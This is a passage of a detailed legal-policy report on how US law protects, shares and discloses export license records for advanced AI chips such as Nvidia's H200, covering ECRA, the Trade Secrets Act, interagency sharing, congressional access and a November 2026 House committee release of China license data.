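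Much of an H200 application fits this description, including the price, the customers and the number of units shipped to US buyers. An inspector's account of how a foreign data center operates might fit it too, because the act protects "any person, firm, partnership, corporation, or association". A country's total of licensed H200s could also count as confidential statistical data, because it would describe only Nvidia's business.

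Section 1761(h)(1) of ECRA and section 301(g) of Title 13 are limited to public disclosure, but the Trade Secrets Act also covers private disclosure, such as handing a file to a foreign ministry. The Department of Justice noted in 1981 that, read literally, the act would seem to stop one federal agency from giving information to another, and that the question was unsettled.

Everything therefore depends on the words "authorized by law". A statute need not mention the particular disclosure, because the attorney general had advised in 1953 that general authorization was enough. The Justice Department listed four accepted sources of authority:

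- a subpoena;
- a request from a congressional committee acting within its jurisdiction;
- a regulation, if the statute behind it gives the agency power, expressly or by necessary implication, to waive confidentiality;
- a necessary implication of a statute.

The condition on regulations comes from *Chrysler v. Brown*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision. Chrysler sued to stop a defense agency from releasing the company's reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The government relied on Labor Department regulations that allowed the release. The Court held that these regulations were not "law" under the Trade Secrets Act, because Congress had not given the department the power to make them and the department had not invited public comment first.

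The regulation on shipment filings has a firmer legal basis, because Title 13 expressly lets the Secretary regulate disclosure. However, the Census Bureau adopted the regulation's present structure in 2014 without first asking for comments, citing good cause. An exporter might raise this in court, but the government could answer that section 301(g) already allows the Secretary to release filings.

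The best authority for sharing license records is probably the Secretary's national-interest determination. The Justice Department reached this conclusion about the 1979 law, which had much the same test as ECRA. It reasoned that if the Secretary may release information to the public, the Secretary may also take the smaller step of giving it only to selected recipients, and may do so for a whole class of information at once. The State Department relies on the same kind of power for its standing determinations on arms exports in the Code of Federal Regulations.

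The opinion concerned only federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and as the executive branch's own view, it does not bind the courts. An exporter could object to sharing the data with a foreign government because its employees, unlike those of a US agency, generally do not face American penalties for leaking it. But a public release would leave no restrictions on anyone, so the objection is mainly a reason for the Secretary to attach conditions to the sharing.

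BIS may need the determination even if giving data to an ally is not "public disclosure" under ECRA. In that case section 1761(h)(1) would not forbid the transfer, but it would not authorize it either. In 1981 the Justice Department made this point about transfers between federal agencies, and it applies at least as strongly to transfers to foreign agencies. If BIS relied only on the word "public", its employees could lack a defense under the Trade Secrets Act.

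A company would have more trouble enforcing the Trade Secrets Act than the government would, because the Court held in *Chrysler* that the act gives companies no right to sue. They can still challenge an unlawful release under the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA excludes actions taken under it from that kind of review, but the exclusion does not cover shipment filings, so an exporter could probably ask a judge to stop the Census Bureau from releasing one.

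### Named individuals, classified material and open investigations

The Privacy Act restricts disclosure of records about individuals when an agency keeps them in a system that it searches by name or another identifier. It protects US citizens and permanent residents, not companies, so it does not cover most of the buyers in chip records. Commerce noted in 2009 that nearly all transactions in its trade data involved only businesses.

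Where the Privacy Act applies, an agency needs the person's written consent or a statutory exception to disclose a record. One exception is for a "routine use" the agency has announced in advance. Commerce's 2009 list of routine uses for trade data covers sharing with US statistical and enforcement agencies, and with Statistics Canada for imports, but has no general provision for foreign governments. Commerce would probably have to publish a new routine use to send people's names abroad. Removing the names would be simpler, since they aren't needed to count chips.

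An executive order sets most of the rules for classified material, and the agency that classified it normally decides whether to share it. The Commerce Secretary's finding under ECRA does not override another agency's classification. Because BIS analysts use intelligence reports to choose some of their end-use checks, the reasons for visiting a data center could be classified even if the officer's report on the chips is not.

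Open investigations have some protection even within the government. ECRA's duty to share applies only as far as it is consistent with protecting intelligence and law enforcement "sources, methods, and activities". If investigators may withhold details from another US agency, they are unlikely to give them to an international body. Court secrecy rules also cover evidence presented to a grand jury, and releasing it outside law enforcement usually requires a judge's permission. A compute census would therefore have the most trouble getting records on chips that officials suspect have been diverted, which are the chips governments would most want to find.

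Several of these protections can apply to one shipment, and each has to be lifted separately:

| Type of record | What protects it | Who can lift the protection |
|---|---|---|
| License record or end-use check report | ECRA, section 1761(h)(1) | The Commerce Secretary, by finding release in the national interest |
| Shipment filing | 13 U.S.C. 301(g) and 15 CFR 30.60 | The Commerce Secretary or the Census Director, by finding secrecy contrary to the national interest |
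| Company answers to censuses and surveys | 13 U.S.C. 9 | No official, outside the exceptions that Congress has written |
| Business secrets in any federal file | Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Anyone with authority under another law, probably including the Secretary through a national-interest finding |
| Records about named US citizens and permanent residents | Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a | The person, by consent, or the agency, under an exception such as a published routine use |
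| Classified material | Mainly an executive order | Normally the agency that classified it |
| Evidence from an open investigation | ECRA, section 1761(h)(1), and grand jury rules where they apply | The Commerce Secretary for ECRA; usually a judge for grand jury material |

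## Sharing records between US agencies

Section 1761(h)(1) of ECRA forbids only public disclosure, so it does not stop BIS from giving a license record to another federal agency. Section 1761(h)(3) requires officials to share some export control information within the government and lets them share more. BIS's computer systems and habits have probably limited what other agencies see more than the statute has.

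### Who must share and who may

The officials who run export controls for the President must give any information they obtain that is relevant to enforcing ECRA to each appropriate agency with enforcement responsibilities. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* lists these officials as the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". For example, if Energy Department staff learned that a cloud company had resold its H200s, the department would have to tell BIS.

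The main agencies that enforce ECRA are BIS, the Department of Homeland Security, whose customs officers inspect exports, and the Justice Department, which prosecutes violations. The President must ensure that these agencies exchange any licensing and enforcement information "necessary to facilitate enforcement efforts". They must also consult regularly with one another and with other agencies that obtain such information.

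The U.S. Code allows an agency with no enforcement authority under ECRA to receive licensing or enforcement information "on a case-by-case basis". Congress did not specify who decides or what the requesting agency must show, and it did not require a national-interest determination.

The intelligence agencies probably have to share more information than they can expect to receive. The Director of National Intelligence must pass on information relevant to enforcement, but ECRA does not seem to give intelligence agencies any enforcement authority, so they would receive BIS's records only case by case. Defense, State and Energy have better access because their staff review license applications, though they might need BIS's permission to use the applications for another purpose, such as counting chips.

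The duty to share does not cover intelligence or law enforcement sources and methods. If an intelligence agency learned from an intercepted call that chips had left a data center in Malaysia, it could withhold the intercept, but it should still tell BIS that the chips had moved, unless that fact alone would expose the source. The rule on exchanges between enforcement agencies has a narrower exception, covering only law enforcement sources and methods.

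### The 1981 Justice Department opinion

In 1981 the Justice Department's Counsel for Intelligence Policy asked whether the 1979 export law prevented the Commerce Secretary from making one general finding that routine sharing with law enforcement and intelligence agencies was in the national interest. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on August 24 of that year in an opinion that also considered the Trade Secrets Act. The opinion covers only transfers between federal agencies and interprets only the 1979 law, whose section 12(c) then had no paragraph on sharing between agencies.

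The lawyers began with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress had passed after the Counsel sent in the question. The act let an agency give another agency information from an "information collection request" if the transfer was "not inconsistent with any applicable law". The Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and paperwork, could also order the transfer. An information collection request meant identical questions, or identical record-keeping rules, for ten or more people. This included license application forms and the records that Commerce inspected under its standard record-keeping rules.

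The lawyers then considered when a transfer would be inconsistent with another law. A House committee had explained that the other law must ban either sharing between agencies or all disclosure outside the agency. A ban on public disclosure would not be enough unless the transfer would "inexorably lead" to public release. The Senate had also deleted an exception for transfers that conflicted with an agency's policy, so a policy of secrecy at Commerce would not make a transfer unlawful.

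The lawyers concluded that section 12(c) barred only disclosure to the public, so Commerce could give license applications to the FBI without a national-interest determination. They thought the meaning was clear for licensing information obtained after June 30, 1980, which Commerce had to withhold from "public disclosure". The wording for older information was stricter. Officials could not let it be "published or disclosed", which could have meant that nobody outside Commerce was allowed to see it. The lawyers read this as a ban on public disclosure too, because the debates showed that members of Congress had been worried about business competitors. Representative Fascell, for instance, said the forms asked for customers' names and prices, which ought to be trade secrets.

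For information that did not come from a standard form, the lawyers relied instead on the Secretary's power to make a national-interest determination for a whole class of records. Because the Secretary makes these determinations under the President's supervision, the President can direct the Secretary to make one. President Jimmy Carter had already done so to give law enforcement and intelligence agencies routine access.

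Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, staff of an agency that receives the information are subject to the same laws against unlawful disclosure, and the same penalties, as Commerce staff. The FBI, for example, would normally need a determination from the Commerce Secretary before publishing a license application.

### How far the opinion applies to ECRA

The conclusion that the confidentiality rule bars only public disclosure applies at least as well to ECRA. Section 1761(h)(1) uses the same phrase, and section 1761(h)(3) would make little sense if (h)(1) confined license records to BIS.

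Congress rewrote the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1995 but kept its provision on sharing information between agencies. That provision should cover chip license applications and the reports that exporters must now file on some unlicensed sales. It probably does not cover an officer's account of an end-use check, or the sales records that Commerce requested from Nvidia in the Megaspeed case, since that request went to a single company. This gap matters less under ECRA because section 1761(h)(3) covers both licensing and enforcement information.

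Section 1761(h) expressly forbids congressional committees and GAO staff from passing on confidential information, with some exceptions. It has no equivalent sentence for federal agencies, so the Paperwork Reduction Act is still useful here. The wording of section 1761(h)(1) also suggests that other agencies must protect the information, because it requires the government to withhold it from the public and does not limit that duty to Commerce. The Defense Department, for example, would almost certainly have to refuse a FOIA request for its copy of an H200 application.

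The opinion is a weaker guide to routine sharing with agencies that do not enforce ECRA. In 1981 the lawyers saw no obstacle to regularly giving intelligence agencies whole classes of records. Congress has since written "case-by-case" into the statute, and a permanent data feed is hard to describe that way. Commerce could argue that section 1761(h)(3)(D) only grants permission and leaves intact the Secretary's power to make a determination for a whole class. That is probably right, but a cautious Secretary would make that determination before starting a feed.

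President Trump's order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025) does little to settle this. It directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records. It also gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that stood in the way. However, the access is for finding and eliminating waste, fraud and abuse, which is not the purpose of a chip count, and it applies only as far as the law allows. In December 2025, Representative Houchin introduced a House bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), that would codify the order.

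### What the license reviewers can see

BIS processes license applications in an unclassified system called CUESS. It sends them to Defense, State and Energy through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS has given reviewers at those departments access to CUESS only at times, such as during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages. It keeps other relevant documents on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff can access.

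That website holds BIS's Bona Fides Information Reports, which assess the risk posed by foreign parties to an export. BIS does not upload these reports to USXPORTS, so Energy officials do not always know that one exists. Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the dispute procedure, in which all the agencies receive more information.

BIS also removed conditions from licenses without telling the agencies that had proposed them. Defense officials identified seven licenses that lacked conditions the agencies had agreed on in the dispute procedure. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said that the conditions on three repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and that those on the other two concerned items or uses that were not part of the export. Seven is a small number compared with the 37,943 applications BIS processed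 in 2023, but Defense staff found the changes only while looking up old licenses as precedents, so there may be others.

License conditions matter less than quantities for a chip count, but the episode shows that another agency's copy of a license file may be out of date. BIS told GAO that it would help to change CUESS so that its documents could pass into USXPORTS, and BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernizing its computer systems. Commerce accepted GAO's four recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four as open.

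The State Department has a similar problem among its own offices. Its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses arms exports, keeps an internal watch list. GAO recommended that the directorate share relevant information from the list with the State bureau that reviews Commerce's firearms licenses.

### Sharing in enforcement cases

BIS works with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury on its advanced chip rules, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code also provides for a center to coordinate export enforcement. A Homeland Security official directs the center, with one deputy from Commerce and one from Justice, and the Director of National Intelligence appoints a liaison from the intelligence agencies. At least as the order describes it, the center brings together most of the people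 who would know about diverted chips.

In the Megaspeed case, records moved from one department to another. The departments do not usually comment on open investigations, but they did so in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) to correct what they called inaccurate information. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes the timeline. Commerce opened the case after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. After the inspection in Singapore, where BIS agents also interviewed the company's chief executive, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The joint statement did not announce any charges against Megaspeed.

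Prosecutors in such a case need the seller's records and the agents' account of the visit. ECRA protects both from public disclosure, but section 1761(h)(3) requires BIS to give them to the prosecutors. The departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, so these transfers are probably fairly common.

BIS can share only what its staff have recorded, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found omissions in its China audit. Specialists are supposed to send an unfavorable or unverified inspection result to a supervisor within five days. Among the 76 late files, they had failed to open investigative leads in five cases and to add the Chinese companies to the internal watch list in 13. BIS screens license applications against that list, so until it corrected the omissions after the audit, a company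 with such a result could have applied for more goods without extra scrutiny. The agencies reviewing its application might not have known about the inspection either.

### Which agency could count the chips

BIS is the obvious agency to assemble a national count because it already holds the licenses, the reports on some unlicensed sales and the results of end-use checks. Its holdings will grow under the November 2026 rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status. BIS would learn about some chips from these licenses before anyone installs them in a server, but not about chips from designers with that status, who probably account for most of the supply.

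For the rest, BIS would have to ask others:

| What BIS would need | Who has it | How BIS could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment filings | Census Bureau | Its existing access, if the terms allow this use; otherwise a new agreement |
| Seizures and evidence of smuggling | Homeland Security and Justice | The duty to share in section 1761(h)(3), apart from sources, methods and grand jury material |
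| Reports of diverted chips | Intelligence agencies | The same duty, if the information is relevant to enforcement |
| Sales inside the United States | Chip designers and server makers | A demand for records under ECRA, or voluntary reports |

Records of sales inside the United States would be the hardest to get. ECRA lets the Commerce Secretary require records from anyone subject to the statute, but only to enforce it. BIS could argue that it cannot spot missing chips without knowing how many were sold at home. The case for using this power would be weaker for a count intended only to prepare for treaty talks.

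The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more companies identical questions. BIS could question Nvidia and a few other chip designers without approval, but their answers would fall outside the act's sharing provision, so BIS would have to rely on section 1761(h)(3) to share them with other agencies.

Homeland Security is the most plausible alternative to BIS. It has enforcement authority, so it can request licensing and enforcement information without justifying each request separately, as long as the count helps enforcement. The Defense Department has the applications that pass through USXPORTS, but it would also need end-use check results and unlicensed-sale reports from BIS and shipment filings from the Census Bureau. BIS may share its records with Defense only case by case, because Defense reviews licenses but does not enforce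 ECRA.

The State Department might want a count to support negotiations over limits on computing power, which is not an enforcement purpose. It could ask BIS for a defined set of records, such as every license for chips under 3A090 since October 2022, and BIS could reasonably treat the request as one case. If State wanted regular updates, the Commerce Secretary could make a determination for the whole class of records, and the President could direct the Secretary to make it.

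## What Congress can obtain and make public

BIS may refuse to give the State Department license records for purposes other than enforcement, but by law it cannot refuse a request from the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Under section 1761(h)(2) of ECRA, the confidentiality rule does not authorize officials to withhold information from Congress or GAO. Officials must supply records to certain members of Congress on request, and a committee can make the records public if it meets one condition. Commerce has often responded late or only in part. Even so, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has published license data at least three times, most recently in November 2026, when it released records on AI chips for China.

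### Who may ask, and for what

The chairman or the ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party) of any committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" can request records. Either can do so alone, so the minority party can obtain license files even when the majority has no interest in them. Other members have to persuade one of these leaders to ask.

Under the U.S. Code, congressional committees may request "any information obtained at any time" under ECRA, the EAR or the 1979 export law, including license applications and reports. ECRA's rules on sharing between agencies protect intelligence and law enforcement sources, but its paragraph on Congress has no exception for those sources, trade secrets or open investigations. A committee chairman could therefore ask for an H200 application with its list of remote customers, the officer's report on the end-use check,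 and the exporter's reports on unlicensed sales.

Officials could dispute the term "obtained", which fits an exporter's application better than a memorandum by BIS staff. BIS might say that it wrote its reasons for approving a license and did not obtain them. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, read the provision more broadly. They take it to cover approvals, license conditions and the evidence behind a decision, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from Meeks's office. The sentence that denies any authority to withhold information from Congress supports their reading, because it is not limited to information that BIS obtained. But that sentence covers only the confidentiality section, so the administration could still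 rely on something outside it, such as executive privilege, the President's claim to keep some internal advice from Congress.

Congress also left "appropriate jurisdiction" undefined. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees clearly qualify, since ECRA requires the President to notify both before amending the EAR. Other committees are less certain to qualify. In November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees, opened an investigation of the H200 sales. The United States collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the country for testing, and they called this an unconstitutional tax on exports. In a letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they asked Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia's license applications, but they did not request the records or cite ECRA. They may have doubted that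 jurisdiction over taxes was enough, or they may only have wanted to ensure that no records were destroyed before they requested any.

GAO's access is subject to section 716 of title 31, the general statute on its access to agency records. That statute lets the head of GAO sue an agency for records, with exceptions for foreign intelligence and some other sensitive files. Section 1761(h)(2) has no similar provision letting committees sue. GAO staff may give confidential submissions, and information that would identify an individual, only to Congress.

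### When a committee may publish

A committee, subcommittee or member may not disclose information that an exporter submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". The Commerce Secretary can also release protected records, but must find that release is in the national interest. The committee's standard sounds harder to meet, but ECRA sets no criteria for either finding. A company has little chance of overturning the committee's finding, because Congress is not an agency and so is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act.

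A committee chairman can obtain export license records alone, but neither the chairman nor a subcommittee can publish them without the full committee's approval. The committee does not have to notify the exporter or the Commerce Department before it releases them.

The ban covers less information than the rule that binds BIS. It applies to information "submitted on a confidential basis", which fits an exporter's application much better than an inspector's rating of a data center. Totals fall somewhere in between, because BIS calculates them from confidential submissions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has not tried to use this gap, and has treated even totals as something for the committee to release.

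A member who broke the rule would probably face few legal consequences. Subsection (h) provides no penalty, and the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from being questioned "in any other Place" about speech or debate in either house. Courts have extended this protection to other legislative acts, such as committee hearings, votes and reports. Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest in its record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected what he did at the hearing but not his arrangements with a private publisher. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), it held that the clause does not protect press releases or newsletters.

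A member could read an H200 application aloud at a hearing without a committee vote, and prosecutors and companies could do little about it. Posting the application online with a press release would be riskier. In either case, the House or Senate could discipline the member, but a majority that wanted the information made public would have little reason to.

### What BIS sent when a committee asked

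Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, spent more than two years asking BIS for license data as the ranking member of House Foreign Affairs. When he became chairman in January 2023 he reissued his requests in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The letter, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), included a log of the replies. Four of the entries concerned licenses:

| Date of request | What McCaul asked for | What BIS had sent by January 2023 |
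|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | License data on all Chinese companies on the Entity List, with regular updates | One batch in May 2021, on Huawei and SMIC only |
| March 2021 | All license decisions on SMIC | Nothing |
| March 2022 | License decisions on SMIC every month | A two-page letter in December 2022, without license data |
| November 2022 | Records on licenses for US graphics chips, end-use checks and other matters under the October 2022 chip controls | A two-page letter and 13 letters in which BIS had told companies that they needed licenses |

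Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and phones, and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) makes chips for other companies. Both were on the Entity List, but the log covers none of the many other Chinese companies that were also on it.

The log is one side's account and does not give BIS's reasons. Commerce might have had a technical objection to two of the requests, the letters of March 2021 and March 2022. McCaul sent them jointly with Senator Marco Rubio and signed as a member of Congress, without mentioning the committee post that gave him the right to records. That objection would not apply to the November 2020 request, which he made expressly as ranking member. He sent that request during Donald Trump's first term, so administrations of both parties contributed to the delay.

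ECRA sets no deadline for officials to answer and no penalty if they do not. As chairman, McCaul gave Commerce two weeks, warned that the committee might use "compulsory process", meaning a subpoena, and said he would review whether Commerce should keep running the export control system. A ranking member has the same right to records but normally cannot issue a subpoena without the majority, and so has much less power to enforce that right.

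Democrats had a similar experience after they lost their majorities. On December 22, 2025, two weeks after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, Meeks and Warren asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, for the records behind the decision by January 12 and for a briefing before BIS approved any license. They later complained that the administration was nearly two months late, according to a summary of their statement by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company. In July 2026, Warren made another demand under the statute, this time about enforcement of the chip controls (Senate Banking Committee Democrats, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

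### The releases of 2021 and 2023

In October 2021 the committee published totals for Huawei and SMIC, the two companies covered by BIS's only batch of data. Over about six months, BIS had approved 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. In March 2022, McCaul and Rubio wrote that BIS was denying less than one percent of applications to sell to SMIC.

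The committee released the data with support from both parties while Democrats controlled the House. McCaul said the data brought "concrete statistics" to a debate that had relied on rhetoric and anecdotes, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*.

The second release, in early 2023, covered all Chinese companies on the Entity List, but only for January 3 to March 31, 2022. BIS had approved licenses worth more than $23 billion and denied 8 percent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*. McCaul, by then chairman, thanked Meeks for supporting the release. His January log had not listed any such data, so BIS apparently supplied it after he threatened a subpoena. It was still much less than the quarterly updates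 he had requested in 2020.

BIS objected that snapshots like these mislead, and the committee's notice of the 2023 release, *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, linked to a BIS statement. The objection has some merit because a license sets only a maximum, so $61 billion in licenses for Huawei was not $61 billion in sales. Exporters may also ask for more than they expect to sell, to avoid applying again. Suppliers to a Chinese company on the Entity List may need licenses even for ordinary parts, so a dollar total does not show how sensitive the goods were. One very large license can also distort the total for a three-month period.

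However, BIS could have answered most of these points by adding shipment figures or a breakdown by type of goods, or by publishing regular totals. McCaul requested quarterly updates, which would have addressed the problem of relying on one quarter, but BIS did not provide them.

### The annual report under Public Law 119-34

Congress responded by making some of the reporting automatic. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, took effect on August 19, 2025, and added a subsection to ECRA's section on licensing. It requires the Commerce Secretary to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a report every year, if funds are available. The first was due by August 19, 2026.

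The report must cover the previous year and include:

- for each license application, the applicant, the item and its classification number, the end user and its location, an estimated value, the decision and the date of submission;
- the date, location and result of end-use checks;
- aggregate statistics on all the applications.

The first item follows McCaul's letter of November 2020 almost word for word, though the law leaves out some of his other requests. He wanted quarterly reports, the views of the other agencies that reviewed each license, and end users' locations outside China as well as inside it. The letter did not specifically request quantities, and the law does not specifically require them. A committee would have to estimate the number of AI chips from the value and the price per chip, which can vary with the size of the order and the other equipment in the sale.

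The law's biggest limit is that the report covers only buyers that meet its definition of a "covered entity". The company must be in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also be on Commerce's Entity List or its Military End-User List, which names companies that BIS considers part of a foreign military's supply chain. The report will therefore leave out applications to sell chips to unlisted Chinese companies, even though H200 sales to them also need a license. It will also leave out buyers in Malaysia or Singapore, even if their parent companies are listed, because neither country is under a US arms embargo.

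The Pentagon keeps a third list, under section 1260H of a 2021 defense law, of companies it considers linked to China's military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on it. This list is separate from the Entity List, as RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out, and Public Law 119-34 does not mention it. Unless Commerce has also put these companies on one of its own lists, BIS can leave their AI chip licenses out of the annual report. Congress could fix this with a short amendment that added the Pentagon's list to the definition or covered every advanced chip license, whoever the buyer was.

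The law also requires the Secretary to omit anything that might jeopardize an open investigation. That is reasonable for a report sent to two committees and their staff, but it removes the companies officials suspect most. Section 1761(h)(2) has no such exception, so a chairman could request the omitted records separately, though BIS would probably resist.

Everything in the report except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure under section 1761(h)(1). BIS could therefore publish the statistics without a national-interest determination, and the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

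It is less clear whether a committee could vote to publish the rest. The committee's power to release records applies to information it received on request under section 1761(h)(2), but the annual report arrives without a request. The only exception to the protection in section 1761(h)(1) is a determination by the Secretary. A chairman could avoid the question by requesting the same records under section 1761(h)(2) and asking the committee to vote on releasing them.

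### The release of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 AI chip and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, to China. The committee called this "the most detailed public disclosure in the history" of ECRA. Earlier releases gave totals, but this one listed buyers, quantities and, in some cases, the companies that would install the chips.

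Accounts of who authorized the release differ. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) attributes it to Mast, a Florida Republican, who "exercised his authorities" under ECRA. But ECRA only lets a chairman obtain records, and publishing them requires a determination by the full committee. RedState, a conservative news site, quotes a statement in which the committee found that withholding the records was "contrary to the national interest", which is the finding the statute requires. The committee reportedly agreed to the release by unanimous consent, meaning that no member objected when the chairman proposed it. If so, the publication was lawful, and the committee's press release credited Mast with a decision the full committee made.

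The distinction could matter if a company sued. Mast's office published the records through a press release that linked to Scribd, a commercial document-sharing site, and the Speech or Debate Clause protects such publicity less than it protects a committee hearing. The committee's finding is the better defense, because companies would find it hard to show that the disclosure was unlawful if the committee had made the determination that Congress required.

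The main document was a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, covering applications since December 2025. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report by a local news site. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, gave the same totals in rounded form.

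Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the approvals for several large buyers by maker:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | About 75,000 | About 75,000 | About 150,000 |
| DiDi companies | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None | 75,000 |

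BIS also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Other buyers account for the remaining chips, roughly 358,000 or about 40 percent of the total.

BIS probably limited each buyer to 75,000 chips from each maker, since that figure appears so often. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today. Business Today also reports that BIS approved Tencent's requests in full, but this is hard to reconcile with J News Network's report that Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Nvidia may have replaced that application with a smaller one. If so, the 3.4 million total may count some of the same demand twice and would be a poor measure of how many chips Chinese companies wanted.

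Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list, and they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. The criticism is stronger for Tencent than for the others, because the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025, well before Nvidia and AMD applied. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew the listing, and restored it in June. The BIS summary was written between the withdrawal and the June relisting, so those three were not formally on the list at the time, but BIS knew at least that the Pentagon had considered them.

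BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped". That was probably accurate in May, when Reuters reported that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, but it was out of date by November. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few", and Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China for the three months ending in October. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments, including those that BIS had already approved. China therefore has some H200s, but probably far fewer than Nvidia's share of the 879,868. The shipment filings would give a much better figure, but the release did not include them.

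Commerce, Nvidia and AMD replied without disputing the figures. Commerce said its licensing followed the January 2026 rule, including its national security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". AMD said it complied with US export control law and maintained "rigorous processes" to ensure this. None of the three addressed the committee's main complaint, which was about who the buyers were.

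The company names in the applications were the most useful part. The committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application had rated the risk of diversion as "low", but its summary mentioned public reports of possible diversion through Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, which appeared on several Nvidia applications. According to RedState, *New York Times* reporters had found the listed offices of Maginfra and New Matrix empty.

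RedState also found an April 6 application for 40,800 H200s for New Century Lettall Data Service. Citing the *Times*, it says relatives of Megaspeed's former chief executive have links to the company's parent. Nvidia says it has never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not. The allegations come from press investigations and a partisan site, and no court has tested them. Still, outsiders could make the connection only because the committee had published names, since a total for China would not have let anyone check whether a particular buyer had an office.

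Publishing the names also did commercial harm, because Nvidia and AMD can now each see how many chips BIS allowed the other to sell to Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi. Congress wrote the 1979 rule partly to prevent this. The data was six months old when it was published, which reduced the harm somewhat. Quayle's 1979 proposal would have had the same delay but left out the names.

### Hearings and interviews after the release

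The release led to more oversight within two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee and then withdrew. On December 1, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to subpoena him, and about an hour later the White House confirmed that Lutnick would testify, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*. Scott also called on Kessler to testify, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler to appear on December 3. A few days later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, asked for a joint public hearing with Lutnick on December 17, according to Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

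Scott's threat got an answer in an hour, while McCaul's written requests had gone unanswered for months or years. The difference is probably political, since committee chairmen had subpoena power throughout. In 2026 the chairman belonged to the President's party, at least one other Republican on the committee said he would support the subpoena, and the subject was in the news every day. ECRA gives committees a strong right to records, but how quickly officials respond depends mostly on politics.

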